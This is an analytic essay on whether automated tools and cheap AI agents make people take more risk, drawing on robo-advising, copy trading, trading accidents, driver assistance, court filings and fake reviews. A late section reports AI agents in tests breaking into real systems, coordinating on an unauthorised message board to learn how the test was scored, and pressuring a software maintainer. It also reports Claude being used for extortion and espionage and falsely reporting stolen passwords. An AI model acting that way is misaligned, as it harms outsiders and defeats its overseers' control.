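D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi (2018), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising*, followed clients of an Indian brokerage that introduced an automated adviser in July 2015. The program started with the shares a client already owned, could add up to 15 others, and calculated how much to invest in each. By default, it looked for the portfolio with the highest Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above that of a safe investment, divided by the portfolio's volatility. The client could approve all the trades with one click.

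After clients first used the tool, the annual volatility of their portfolios, measured relative to the market's, fell by about 2 percentage points on average. It fell most among people who had owned only one or two shares, who roughly doubled the number they held. Clients also traded more. Their monthly fees, which rise with trading, went up by about 15%, mostly among people who already owned many different shares, and their returns didn't improve. Taken at face value, these results mean the tool led to more trades but not riskier portfolios.

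People might have turned to the tool just when they were about to change their investments anyway. To address this, D'Acunto and colleagues looked at days when the brokerage's human advisers phoned clients to promote the tool, and compared clients who answered and used it during the call with clients who didn't pick up. In this comparison, the change in volatility was no longer distinguishable from zero, while most of the other results held. The comparison still isn't perfect because, even if answering the phone was luck, the clients who used the tool chose to, and some of those who missed the call would have refused.

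There is no sign here that automated advice makes investors take more risk, and only weak evidence that it makes them take less. The evidence for less risk is a little stronger in the United States. In *Who Benefits from Robo-advising?*, Rossi and Utkus (2020) studied a large service that combines software with human advisers, and found that the service lowered portfolio risk by moving people out of individual shares and into cheap index funds.

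Both services were designed to diversify people's investments. Clients of the Indian brokerage could set their own target for risk or return, but they did so less than 5% of the time. The designers' default probably had more influence on how much risk clients took than any change in how willing they felt to take it.

### Copying the winner

Other tools, on platforms such as eToro, let a user set aside money to copy every trade that a chosen "leader" makes. In *Copy Trading*, Apesteguia, Oechssler and Weidenholzer (2018) tested how such copying affects risk-taking with 176 students in Heidelberg.

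Each student chose one of four assets and decided when to sell it. The safest paid a fixed amount. The price of the riskiest was equally likely to rise by 10% or fall by 3% in each of up to 40 periods. In every period there was also a 4% chance that the price would crash to half its starting value and stay there. Someone who never sold had about a one-in-five chance of avoiding the crash. Everyone then chose again, some after seeing how 80 earlier students had done, ranked from the highest earner to the lowest.

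| Before the second choice, students could | Number of students | Share who picked the riskiest asset, or copied someone who had |
|---|---|---|
| See nothing new | 80 | 32.5% |
| See the ranking | 48 | 47.9% |
| See the ranking and copy anyone on it | 48 | 65% |

The students had also chosen among simple lotteries at the start. Judging by those choices, only one of the 48 students who could copy others should have wanted the riskiest asset, but 31 picked it or copied someone who had.

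Apesteguia and colleagues conclude that the ranking increased risk-taking and that the copy button increased it further. The evidence for the ranking is stronger. The gap between the last two rows is about 17 percentage points, but with 48 students in each group, the margin of error is about 20 points. Much of the apparent effect of delegation may come from seeing a list of winners, most of whom had taken a big risk and been lucky.

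The copy button seems to have made students look less carefully. Of the students who could copy, 29% never looked beyond the top five earners, compared with 4% of those who could only see the ranking. Students who stopped at the top five never saw how badly the riskiest asset could turn out. Seventeen students copied someone, and 12 of them chose the top earner. Students who had been more cautious with the lotteries were somewhat more likely to copy, but this result is shaky because so few students copied.

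The top earner then switched to a much safer asset, so the 12 students who had apparently wanted a gamble didn't get one. Partly because of them, the group that could copy earned the most on average. Someone who delegates gives up control over how much risk they take, and may end up taking more or less than they expected.

On real platforms, copying can also create a moral hazard for the investors being copied. According to Apesteguia and colleagues, eToro paid popular investors up to 2% a year of the money invested in copying them, while the copiers bore the losses. An investor who wants to top the ranking has a reason to gamble, even if none of the copiers would have gambled alone.

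### What happens when delegation gets cheaper?

*Motives for Delegating Financial Decisions* (Freer, Friedman and Weidenholzer, 2026) varied the price of delegating, which few other experiments do. In the experiment, 589 people in Britain chose among lotteries and could pay to have one of five earlier participants' choices instead. The fee was either 10 pence or £1, and £1 was about 15% of average earnings.

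When participants could see the quality and riskiness of earlier participants' decisions but not their earnings, they delegated 62% of the time at the low fee and 48% at the high one. A tenfold difference in the fee therefore changed the delegation rate by only 14 points. When participants also saw past earnings, or saw them instead of the quality rating, the fee made no clear difference, and they delegated about 54% of the time at the low fee and 55% at the high one. Past earnings ranged from £2.50 to £8.50, which may have made even a £1 fee look minor.

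People delegated about half the time even when the two lotteries were identical except that heads and tails were swapped, so skill could make no difference to the choice. Freer and colleagues attribute this to blame shifting in a broad sense that includes not wanting to decide. A follow-up with 200 people, who had to make the choice themselves before they could delegate it, suggests that laziness wasn't the main reason.

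The study found no evidence that people delegate in order to take more risk. Participants were no more willing to delegate a choice that involved different levels of risk than one that didn't, and the risk they had taken themselves was unrelated to the risk rating of the person they picked. But whom they picked depended heavily on the information on the screen. The share of delegators who picked the most cautious person was about twice as large when past earnings were hidden. When past earnings were visible and quality ratings weren't, more than 90% picked one of the two high earners, who were also the two worst decision-makers.

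In *Delegation Decisions in Finance*, Holzmeister, Holmén and colleagues (2020) had 550 working people in Sweden make 25 investment choices, then offered to replace those choices with ones made by an algorithm or a finance professional. Of those offered an algorithm, 37.9% accepted, compared with 25.9% of those offered a professional who would earn the same as the client and 16.9% of those offered a professional on a flat fee.

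Those who delegated also said how much risk they wanted, from 1 (none) to 4 (the highest expected return). They asked for 2.84 on average, but had rated the risk in their own choices at 2.58. This fits the theory that a trusted adviser gives nervous people the confidence to take risks. However, the difference is only a quarter of a point, and people's ratings of their own choices may be inaccurate. Nobody could lose money, since the investments only added to a fixed payment. Freer and colleagues suggest that both results can be right, because wanting more risk may affect what people ask an agent to do without being the reason they delegate.

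The algorithm at least did what clients asked, turning each risk level into a fixed mix of assets, from a guaranteed payment at level 1 to everything in the asset with the highest expected return at level 4. The professionals interpreted the same levels so differently that clients who asked for different levels of risk could end up with similar portfolios. An investor who switches from a human adviser to software may therefore take more or less risk simply because the software follows the instruction more exactly.

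### Someone to blame for a loss

Delegation also changes what people do after an investment goes wrong. Investors tend to sell shares that have risen and keep shares that have fallen, a habit economists call the *disposition effect*. Chang, Solomon and Westerfield (2013), in *Looking for Someone to Blame*, argue that selling at a loss means admitting a mistake, but that investors who use a fund manager can blame the manager instead.

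One study used records of more than 70,000 American households from 1991 to 1996 to examine months in which an investor sold something. Investors sold 21.7% of their shares that were at a loss and were 3.9 percentage points more likely to sell a share at a gain. The pattern reversed for funds that invest in shares. Investors sold 32.5% of the funds at a loss and were 6.6 points less likely to sell one at a gain. The reversal also appeared, in a weaker form, among people who owned both shares and funds, so differences between the people who buy each can't fully explain it.

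Index funds, which follow a fixed list of shares, showed no clear pattern. Their managers make few decisions, so there is little to blame them for. This matches the laboratory finding that people blame an agent only if it seems to have made a choice.

Chang and colleagues then had 520 students trade with imaginary money for 12 weeks. Some students traded funds on a version of the website that replaced "buy" and "sell" with "hire" and "fire" and linked to the managers' biographies. They were even more willing to sell losing funds than the other fund traders, although the funds were the same.

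This is evidence that investors blame agents, not that they take more risk. Selling a bad investment promptly can even be prudent. Investors who expect to be able to blame the manager might buy something riskier, but Chang and colleagues didn't test that. If the theory extends to AI, people should abandon a trading program more quickly when it seems to make its own judgements than when it follows simple rules they chose.

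### AI agents that trade

*Machine Spirits* (2026) cites a Lloyds Banking Group survey in which 56% of British adults had used AI in the previous year to help manage their finances. Of those users, 37% had used it for investment research or recommendations. NiftyTrader (2026) reports that the American brokerage Public went further on March 31, 2026, when it launched live AI agents that trade for ordinary customers.

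Nobody seems to have compared the risks that similar people take with and without such an agent. Most research concerns how the agents themselves behave. *Dissecting AI Trading* (2026) finds that language models trading in a simulated market are more willing to sell an asset that has gained than one that hasn't, even though everyone in the market knows the asset's true value. The Indian brokerage's optimiser reduced this habit in its users, but an agent based on a language model might bring it back.

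An investor who tells an AI agent how much risk to take may not get that level of risk. *Shared Perception, Individual Decisions* (2026) gave agents five profiles, from very tolerant of risk to very averse, and kept everything else the same. More cautious profiles should have produced smaller orders. But among StockAgent agents that bought shares they considered cheap, the average order rose from 0.26% of wealth under the second most cautious profile to 2.10% under the most cautious. Other agents in the same system did place smaller orders as their profiles became more cautious, so the profiles had an effect, but not a reliable one. An investor who asks for caution could therefore end up with more risk than they would have chosen, even if their own appetite for risk hasn't changed.

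A machine can also be more cautious than the person using it. AskFuzz's *AI agents enter day trading but gains remain elusive* describes a software engineer, Jake Nesler, whose agent kept drifting towards large, established companies while he tried to get it to take more risk. He was trading with simulated money, and one hobbyist's experience proves very little.

Data on real use are hard to interpret. CUHK Business School reports that shares people ask AI about more are also traded more. One of the researchers, Professor Wu, warns that the AI probably repeats views already common in the market rather than driving the trading. People may both ask about a share and trade it because it is in the news.

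Even if no individual takes more risk, the market could become riskier. The Ontario Securities Commission's *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing* warns that if most people rely on a few providers, they may all buy and sell the same things at once. Each investor who sold would bear their own loss but also push down the price for everyone else. The investor's cost share in the decision rule does not include that harm to others.

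### The flash crash and Knight Capital

Two famous accidents show how automated trading can do great damage without anybody deciding to take a bigger gamble.

On May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and Commodity Futures Trading Commission described what happened in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*. The market was already nervous that afternoon when a mutual fund company set out to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to a broad index of American shares. It used a program that aimed to sell at a rate equal to 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of the price or how fast the sale went.

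High-speed trading firms bought many of the contracts and then began selling them to one another. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but together kept only about 200. This raised trading volume, so the program sold faster and finished in 20 minutes. The same company had once needed more than five hours to sell that many contracts, using a mix of people and programs that took price and time into account. As buyers withdrew, the fall spread to individual shares, and more than 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% above or below those of moments before. Exchanges later cancelled those trades.

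The mutual fund company was selling to reduce its own risk from a fall in shares it already owned. It was careless about how its instruction would affect others, and the speed of the trading turned that carelessness into a crisis. Deliberate wrongdoing may also have contributed to the crash. Navinder Sarao, a British trader, later pleaded guilty to placing orders he meant to cancel to mislead other traders, although economists disagree about how much he contributed.

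Knight Capital's loss on August 1, 2012 resulted from a simple error. According to the SEC's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new code to one of eight servers. When the market opened, that server started running an old function. While trying to fill 212 small customer orders, Knight's system sent out millions of orders over 45 minutes and traded 397 million shares. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute, and needed other investors to rescue it.

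Knight bore most of the loss itself, so moral hazard is a poor explanation. But the firm had neglected cheap precautions. Nobody had checked the technician's work, and staff didn't act on 97 automatic emails that mentioned the error before trading began. Other traders suffered too. In 75 of the shares, Knight accounted for over a fifth of the trading and helped move the price by more than 5%.

Both cases resemble the one in which the photograph firm set its matching program badly and found out after 50,000 letters had gone out. A paralegal who misunderstood an instruction would have sent a handful before somebody complained. Both differ from the case of landlords using software to set rents, where the firm may profit from the effect on other people.

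The SEC had adopted the *market access rule* in November 2010 to prevent accidents of this kind. Some brokers had been letting customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's name, unchecked. The rule requires any broker with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block certain orders before they arrive. These are orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, and orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The broker must control these checks itself, review them regularly and have its chief executive certify them every year.

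Knight was the first firm the SEC penalised under the rule. Its $12 million fine was less than 3% of what the mistake had already cost. A fine that small gives a firm that bears its own losses little extra incentive to be careful. The rule also makes firms install controls that can block orders. This is more useful because the controls work even when the people in charge are overconfident or haven't noticed a problem.

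### Safer cars, bolder drivers?

Researchers have studied risk compensation in driving for much longer. Peltzman's *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975) examined the American rules of the 1960s that required seat belts, stronger windscreens and steering columns that absorb an impact. Engineering studies implied that without these devices there would be about 20% more road deaths. Peltzman used data from before the rules to estimate how road deaths depended on factors such as income, drinking and the number of young drivers, then predicted deaths for the years that followed. Actual deaths were no lower than predicted, and he concluded that drivers had cancelled out the whole benefit by driving more dangerously.

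To cancel out the benefit of a device that cuts the danger of each mile by a sixth, drivers would have had to take about 20% more risk (5/6 × 1.2 = 1). Peltzman also found signs in his figures over time that fewer people died inside cars while more pedestrians died. If so, some of the risk moved to people the belts didn't protect, and moral hazard may also have been involved. But he didn't find this pattern when he compared states, and anything else that made roads more dangerous after the mid-1960s would also show up as reckless driving in his method.

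Later studies differ on the size of the effect. Cohen and Einav (2003), in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities*, compared American states that passed seat-belt laws at different times. They found that wearing belts saved lives, although fewer than the government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that it led to careless driving. Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006), in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*, found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and inferred that drivers had used the extra safety to get places faster.

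One reason for the difference may be that drivers notice some devices more than others. A seat belt does nothing until there is a crash, while antilock brakes change how the car handles every time the driver brakes hard. In *Target Risk*, the psychologist Gerald Wilde describes a taxi company in Munich that fitted antilock brakes to part of its fleet. Over three years, the taxis with antilock brakes had about as many accidents as the others, and observers found that their drivers drove less carefully. The drivers had always risked injury but had not paid for repairs. When the company made them pay part of the repair costs and threatened to dismiss those with the worst records, accidents fell. Because the company made both changes at once, we can't tell how much the repair charges alone reduced accidents.

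### When the car does some of the driving

Seat belts and brakes protect a driver who still does all the driving, while newer cars take over part of it. With *partial automation*, the car maintains its speed and its distance from the car ahead and steers within its lane, but the driver has to watch the road and take over when something goes wrong.

Drivers pay less attention as they get used to a car that helps them steer. Researchers from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American insurers fund, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and filmed them. After a month with a Volvo that could steer itself within its lane, drivers were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement, such as using a phone, as when they first had the car. They were also 12 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel as when they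 drove without assistance. Only ten people drove the Volvo, so the exact multiples are uncertain, but there is little doubt that drivers became less attentive.

Another IIHS study found that drivers on motorways were also 24% more likely to exceed the speed limit when they used adaptive cruise control or lane centring, and they exceeded it by more. This raises the risk even if the drivers felt no braver. They may speed more because a car set to five miles an hour above the limit stays there, while a driver using the pedal drifts above and below it.

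In 2024, IIHS reported on 14 people who drove more than 12,000 miles with Tesla's Autopilot, which warns drivers who stop paying attention. They received 3,858 warnings. After the first week, the number of warnings that escalated because the driver hadn't responded fell by 64%. But drivers seem to have learned when the warnings would come and fitted their distractions in between, so the warnings changed what they did with their hands more clearly than where they put their attention.

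The overall effect on the number of crashes is harder to determine. Automatic emergency braking, which acts only when a collision is close, roughly halves the rate at which cars run into the vehicle in front, according to IIHS. That is a large benefit even if drivers relax a little. In 2024, IIHS and its sister organisation found no convincing evidence that partial automation reduces crashes. Some cars that had it crashed less often, but this was also true on slow roads, where drivers would rarely have switched it on, so something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible.

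The US road safety regulator identified 467 crashes in its investigation of Autopilot, at least 13 of them fatal. In many of the 467, an attentive driver would have had time to react. Inattention can therefore kill drivers using the system, but these figures don't show whether they would have crashed less without it, because that depends on how many miles they drove and on what roads.

If the car did all the driving, the driver's attention would no longer matter, but people might travel more. Harb and colleagues (2018) imitated a self-driving car by giving 13 people in the San Francisco area a free chauffeur for a week. The distance their cars travelled rose by 83%, partly because they sent the chauffeur on errands without them. The experiment probably exaggerates the effect, because the chauffeur was a week-long novelty and a real self-driving car wouldn't be free. Still, the extra travel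 is a pure volume effect. If driverless cars crashed half as often per mile and people used them 83% more, total crashes would fall by only about 8%.

### What the machine leaves for people to decide

Averaging these results into a single effect of automation would make little sense, because the average would mostly reflect which machines researchers happened to study. The Indian optimiser reduced volatility slightly or not at all, the copy button and ranking together doubled the share of students who chose the riskiest asset, and drivers with lane centring looked away from the road more.

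People's response seems to depend on which decisions the machine takes over. The optimiser chose how to spread the money, and most clients accepted its proposal, so their own taste for risk had little effect. On a copying platform, users still pick whom to follow, but a ranking by profit steers them towards traders who take big risks. A car that steers itself leaves the driver with the dull task of watching for something that almost never happens. With Knight's system, the only decision left to people for 45 minutes was how to switch it off.

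The outcome also depends on whether people can tell how well the machine protects them. A driver who relaxes because emergency braking halves a certain kind of crash may still be safer overall, but one who relaxes as much with a system that has no proven benefit becomes less safe. Drivers who misjudge the system already bear most of the loss, so making them pay more wouldn't help much.

The owner of the photograph firm could misjudge the software in the same way, but has less to lose. Many drivers stop watching the road even though they risk an injury that insurance cannot undo. An owner who stops reading the letters mostly puts other people at risk, so there is even less reason to expect the owner to keep checking.

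## What have people and firms done as AI made action cheap?

Evidence from courts, websites and companies can't isolate the effect of the agent as an experiment can. For each case, we can still ask whether people acted more often, whether each act became riskier, who bore the harm, and whether the same people would have acted without AI. The last question is usually the hardest to answer because nobody recorded what people decided not to do before AI was available.

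### Papers

Researchers use the website arXiv to share papers before peer review, and volunteer moderators check the submissions. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that monthly submissions about doubled in eight years, from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024, and then about doubled again in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026.

Boboris partly credits AI tools, because they speed up some research work. The popularity of AI as a research topic probably matters too. 闻乐 (2026), a writer for a Chinese technology outlet, notes that submissions to arXiv's AI section grew more than sixfold in the same two years, and some of that growth must come from more people studying AI. But Boboris also says that open repositories are receiving more papers per author each month, and growth in the number of researchers can't explain that increase.

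The extra papers seem to be smaller rather than more dangerous. According to 闻乐, arXiv complained of thin papers on narrow subjects and of "salami papers", in which researchers slice one study into several. Slicing gives moderators more papers to check without adding any research. September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets, or about 22 for every 100 papers. Authors do almost none of that work, but this was equally true when papers took months to write, so it looks like a volume effect on top of an old moral hazard, as with the photograph firm's letters.

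Since October 1, 2026, arXiv has allowed each person two submissions a month, and a weak paper uses up half of that allowance even if it is rejected. Even so, Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports a record 42,152 submissions in October. October is a day longer than September, so the daily number rose by only about 1%, compared with average growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The cap may have slowed the growth, but one month is too short to tell. The cap also applies to each submitter, so a team could presumably divide its papers among its members.

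Avasthi (2026), a researcher who opposes the cap, argues that it makes the pace of science depend on how much time moderators have. Someone with AI tools and an automated laboratory can now go from a question to a result in days, and a fixed limit will hold back their good papers as well as their thin ones. Boboris calls the cap a stopgap. The cap does push authors to send their best two papers, but an author with five good ones has to wait.

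### Lawsuits

American federal courts can't turn lawsuits away just because too many arrive. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) counts civil cases in which at least one side had no lawyer, excluding prisoners' cases. These averaged 23,210 a year from 2005 to 2022 and reached 41,490 in 2025. By May 2026, that year's count was 29,323, already more than in all of 2023, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026).

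Nearly all the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases in which only the plaintiff had no lawyer rose from an average of 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant had none fell slightly. Easier drafting should mainly affect plaintiffs, because defendants don't choose to be in court. The increase was also concentrated in cases where writing the complaint is much of the work, such as civil rights and foreclosure. Patent and other complex cases barely changed.

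Shah and Levy also ran 200 complaints from each year through a program that detects AI-written text. It flagged one of the 800 complaints from 2019 to 2022, 1% of those from 2023, and 18% of those from early 2026. The sample included complaints written by lawyers, whose cases were probably over-represented, so the share among people without lawyers could well be higher than 18%. A briefing by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, *AI-Powered Pro Se Litigation Is Flooding Federal Courts*, mistakenly presents the 18% as the share among people without lawyers.

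Shah and Levy don't claim to have proved that AI caused the increase. Everyone got access to the tools at once, so there is no group without them for comparison. But the share of cases without a lawyer had stayed near 11% for two decades, and it is hard to think of anything besides AI that would have raised it so quickly across the country.

Some of these plaintiffs might otherwise have hired a lawyer. Cohen-Sasson found that plaintiffs without lawyers filed 2,271 more cases per quarter after ChatGPT's release than before it, while lawyers filed 1,017 fewer. If the plaintiffs in all 1,017 of those cases had represented themselves instead, they would account for 45% of the increase, and the rest would be lawsuits that nobody would have filed before. This is only a rough upper limit, because more people could have switched if lawyers found new clients to replace them. Shah and Levy's early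 analysis suggests that people who already sued without lawyers are also suing more often, but that new plaintiffs account for much more of the increase.

Even before AI, plaintiffs who sued without a lawyer usually lost. Their loss rate was 96% from 1998 to 2017, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. If easier drafting with AI brings in weaker cases, outcomes should have worsened, but Shah and Levy found little change among cases that ended within 180 days.

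| How cases without a lawyer ended | Before capable AI | After |
|---|---|---|
| A judge dismissed the case | about 60% | 63% |
| The two sides settled | about 20% | 23% |
| The person without a lawyer lost | 19% | 13% |
| The person without a lawyer won | under 1% | under 1% |

This can be true even though Cohen-Sasson found that complaints that looked AI-written were dismissed 7.5 percentage points more often than similar ones. Only about 14% of the complaints in that comparison looked AI-written once Cohen-Sasson had allowed for false alarms. A gap of that size in 14% of cases would raise the overall dismissal rate by about one point, too little to notice in the table. Neither result suggests that the average lawsuit has become much riskier for the person who files it. That person still pays a $405 fee unless the court waives it, and waivers have become less common among people without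 lawyers.

Courts and defendants carry most of the extra burden. Each case now also generates more paperwork. For cases without a lawyer, the average court record from the first 180 days grew from 16.9 entries, such as motions and orders, to 23.3 by the second quarter of 2025. Total entries per court from these cases rose by 158%, but would have risen by only about 87% if each case had stayed as short as before. Cases with lawyers grew longer too, from 18.2 entries to 22.5. Limiting the number of lawsuits would not stop each case from generating more entries.

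Strom (2026), in *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, cites a law firm's count that employment suits by people without lawyers rose 49% in 2025. An employer that has done nothing wrong still has to pay someone to answer the complaint. Chief Judge Patrick Schiltz, quoted by ArentFox Schiff, called the surge "an existential threat to the federal courts". So far the courts seem to be coping better than his warning suggests, since Shah and Levy found that cases took no longer to finish than before the pandemic.

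Some plaintiffs clearly gain. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900. Some of these settlements gave people money they were owed, and in others defendants probably paid to end a weak claim. The counts don't separate the two kinds, so they don't show whether the extra lawsuits do more good than harm.

### Rents

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. The US Justice Department sued RealPage and six landlords, alleging that they had illegally agreed to share private information about their properties. RealPage used this information to train its models and recommend rents to competing landlords. The department said the software also had features that limited rent cuts.

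Landlords have to set a rent for every flat with or without software, so there is little reason to expect software to make them take more decisions. It could instead have made a rent increase safer for the landlord. In an invented example, a landlord lets 100 flats at $1,500 a month and collects $150,000. If the landlord alone raises the rent to $1,600 and ten tenants leave for cheaper flats nearby, the income falls to $144,000. If the neighbouring landlords raise their rents too, tenants can't find cheaper flats nearby, so only three leave and the income rises to $155,200.

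Landlords could already fix rents by phone, and the Justice Department alleged that RealPage hosted meetings where rivals shared sensitive information. But RealPage's software could align rents without a conversation, and landlords could set it to accept recommendations automatically instead of reviewing each one. A landlord who would never call a rival to fix prices might feel comfortable following a program that had access to the rival's figures.

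No court decided whether the landlords had broken the law. RealPage settled in November 2025 without paying damages or admitting wrongdoing (Rico 2025, Associated Press). It agreed to stop using competitors' private data when recommending rents, and to train its models on that data only once it is at least a year old. CRE Daily's *RealPage Settlement Ends DOJ Antitrust Probe Into Rent* reports that landlords who want automatic acceptance now have to switch it on themselves, and that lawsuits by several states and a class action continued after the settlement.

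A judge approved the deal in May 2026 (Dixon, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, 2026). The judge then entered a final judgment against LivCor, one of the landlords (Mealey's, *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute*, 2026). LivCor had agreed to it, and the *LivCor Consent Judgment* (2026) contains no admission of wrongdoing either.

These settlements changed what the software may do, but they don't show that it made landlords bolder. To find out, a researcher would have to compare how rents changed after landlords adopted the software with how they changed at similar buildings in cities where few landlords used it. Even then, rents could have risen because the software estimated demand more accurately, without any coordination among landlords.

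### Reviews

The writing tool Rytr provides clearer evidence of volume. For $29 a month, a subscriber could generate unlimited text, including customer reviews. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, examined the company's records, and its 2024 *Complaint* describes a subscriber who generated more than 39,200 reviews of "replica" designer handbags and watches in one month. That is about 53 an hour, day and night, and more than 13 reviews for a cent at the full price. Another subscriber generated over 83,000 reviews of packing and moving services, and 24 subscribers generated more than 10,000 each.

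Rytr also invented the details, so the subscriber didn't have to make up the lie. Someone typed in only "this product" and "dog shampoo", and the tool wrote a review as a delighted dog owner whose pet smelled better and shed less hair. In the die-roll experiments, people were much more willing to cheat when they could leave the details to a machine, and Rytr's customers could do the same for money. But they still had to copy and post each review themselves, which gave them a chance to read it first.

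If the subscribers posted the reviews, the harm fell on shoppers who bought bad products and on honest businesses that lost customers, but the FTC didn't show that any subscriber had posted one. In December 2024, it banned Rytr from offering the review tool, over the objections of two commissioners. It withdrew the ban after one of the two became chairman. The FTC's *Order Reopening and Setting Aside Order* notes that the complaint never alleged that anyone had published the reviews or that Rytr knew of any misuse. The new leadership also argued that a tool with honest uses isn't illegal just because someone might use it to lie, and that the ban burdened innovation in AI.

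The reversal rested on a different reading of the law, not on new facts about the subscribers. It is hard to imagine an honest use for 39,200 reviews of imitation handbags, so the original complaint probably described real deception, even if it failed to prove it. But a seller of fake designer watches may well have been willing to deceive people before Rytr existed. The tool's records show how many reviews such a person can produce for $29, but not whether the low price led any honest sellers to start deceiving people.

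### Extortion, espionage and software flaws

In 2025 Anthropic published two reports on criminals and spies who had used its AI model, Claude, for much of their work. The August report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a criminal who stole data from at least 17 organisations, including emergency services and health care providers. The criminal threatened to publish the data and sometimes demanded more than $500,000. Claude helped carry out the thefts and decide how much to demand.

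*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, from November, describes how a group that Anthropic believes worked for the Chinese state targeted about 30 organisations and got into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at only a few points. If staff time had been the group's only constraint, the same people could have run five to ten times as many operations.

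Governments spied on one another long before AI, so this group would almost certainly have spied anyway. Cheaper labour lets it try more targets, which is a volume effect. The August report describes a similar change in a North Korean scheme to place workers in technology jobs at foreign companies. The scheme had depended on years of training, but Claude let people with poor coding skills and weak English do the jobs. The extortionist is harder to judge, because we don't know whether one person would have attacked 17 organisations, or any, without the help.

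The victims bore the harm in all of these cases. The attackers' risk could have risen or fallen. Using AI in place of human accomplices leaves fewer people who could testify against the attackers or demand a share of the ransom, but Anthropic could examine the conversations and close the accounts. Claude also made mistakes, and reported to the spies that it had obtained passwords that didn't work. These are only the cases that one company caught on its own systems, so we can't use them to estimate how much crime AI has added.

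Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of software flaws recorded in 2026 passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than double the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Attackers exploited about 1.4% of the flaws, roughly the same share as before.

Because the number of flaws grew so much, a steady share means that attackers exploited many more of them. At 1.4%, they would have exploited about 1,400 of 2026's flaws, compared with fewer than 700 of 2025's. If they had exploited only as many as in 2025, the share would have dropped below 0.7%. Attackers seem to have kept pace with the people who look for flaws, perhaps because AI helped them too, though the figures don't show who used it.

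The number of exploited flaws doesn't measure the number of attacks, since criminals might use one flaw against a single company and another against a million people. Many of the flaws recorded in 2026 had probably been in the software for years before that, and the makers could fix them only once they knew about them. The harm falls mostly on people who haven't installed the fix or who use software whose makers haven't written one.

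### Agents that broke out of their tests

Claude did what the extortionist and the spies wanted, but in the summer of 2026, AI agents attacked outsiders without being asked. Developers test how well their models can break into computers, normally in a closed environment with imitation targets. In July, OpenAI agents taking such a test broke into Hugging Face, a real platform where people share AI models.

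METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, found in its August 2026 report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating through an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

Anthropic then disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic found that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly, dismissing signs that the targets were real.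 Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered other companies' systems during tests.

In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, the same Claude model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) reports that the model attacked just as often when the institute replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test.

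In all of these incidents, the agents exceeded their task. The developers wanted to see what the models could do inside a test, and nobody ordered an attack on Hugging Face or a volunteer's software project. The incidents would be evidence of developers taking more risks only if they had chosen weaker precautions because agents were so cheap to run.

That is possible. A company that hires ten people to test its security can brief each of them, and the testers know they could go to prison for attacking a stranger. Nobody can closely watch 1,200 agents, and running that many makes an accident more likely even if each one is as safe as before. If each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of breaking out, the chance of at least one breakout is about 0.1% with ten agents and about 11% with 1,200. This calculation assumes that the agents act separately, but OpenAI's agents were helping one another.

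Other explanations fit at least as well. Anthropic's configuration mistake looks more like an oversight, such as the server that Knight Capital's technician forgot, than a decision to accept more risk. The British institute did choose to run its test with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, but testers may need to switch off a safeguard to find out what a model can do without it. Hiring people wouldn't have answered that question, so the developers weren't replacing careful human testers with cheaper AI. They would have had to run the agents anyway, though not necessarily so many at once.

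Outsiders who had never agreed to take part bore much of the harm. The developers bore some too. OpenAI's agents also ran commands on the company's own research computers, and California has sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. To find out whether the low cost of running tests made the developers careless, an investigator would need their records from before the tests. A decision to skip a stronger barrier because it would slow down thousands of cheap runs would be good evidence, as would a fall in the time staff spent checking each test as the number of tests grew.

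## Can law and design put the cost back on the principal?

The photograph firm's mistaken letters might cost it a great deal or nothing, depending on which rule a court applies. Under *negligence*, people pay for the harm they cause only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have. Under *strict liability*, they pay however careful they were. Courts usually apply negligence and reserve strict liability mainly for especially dangerous activities. Shavell gives the use of explosives as an example.

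Either rule can make people careful, but people act more often under one than the other. Suppose the firm pays $1 to send a letter by AI. One letter in ten goes to an innocent person, who loses $200 dealing with it, so the expected harm is $20 a letter. Checking a letter costs $3 and cuts the errors to one in 50 and the expected harm to $4. The firm has 50,000 possible targets. Letters to half of them bring in $20 each on average, and letters to the other half bring in $6. Only people who owe the money pay, so the income counts as a gain to society in this example.

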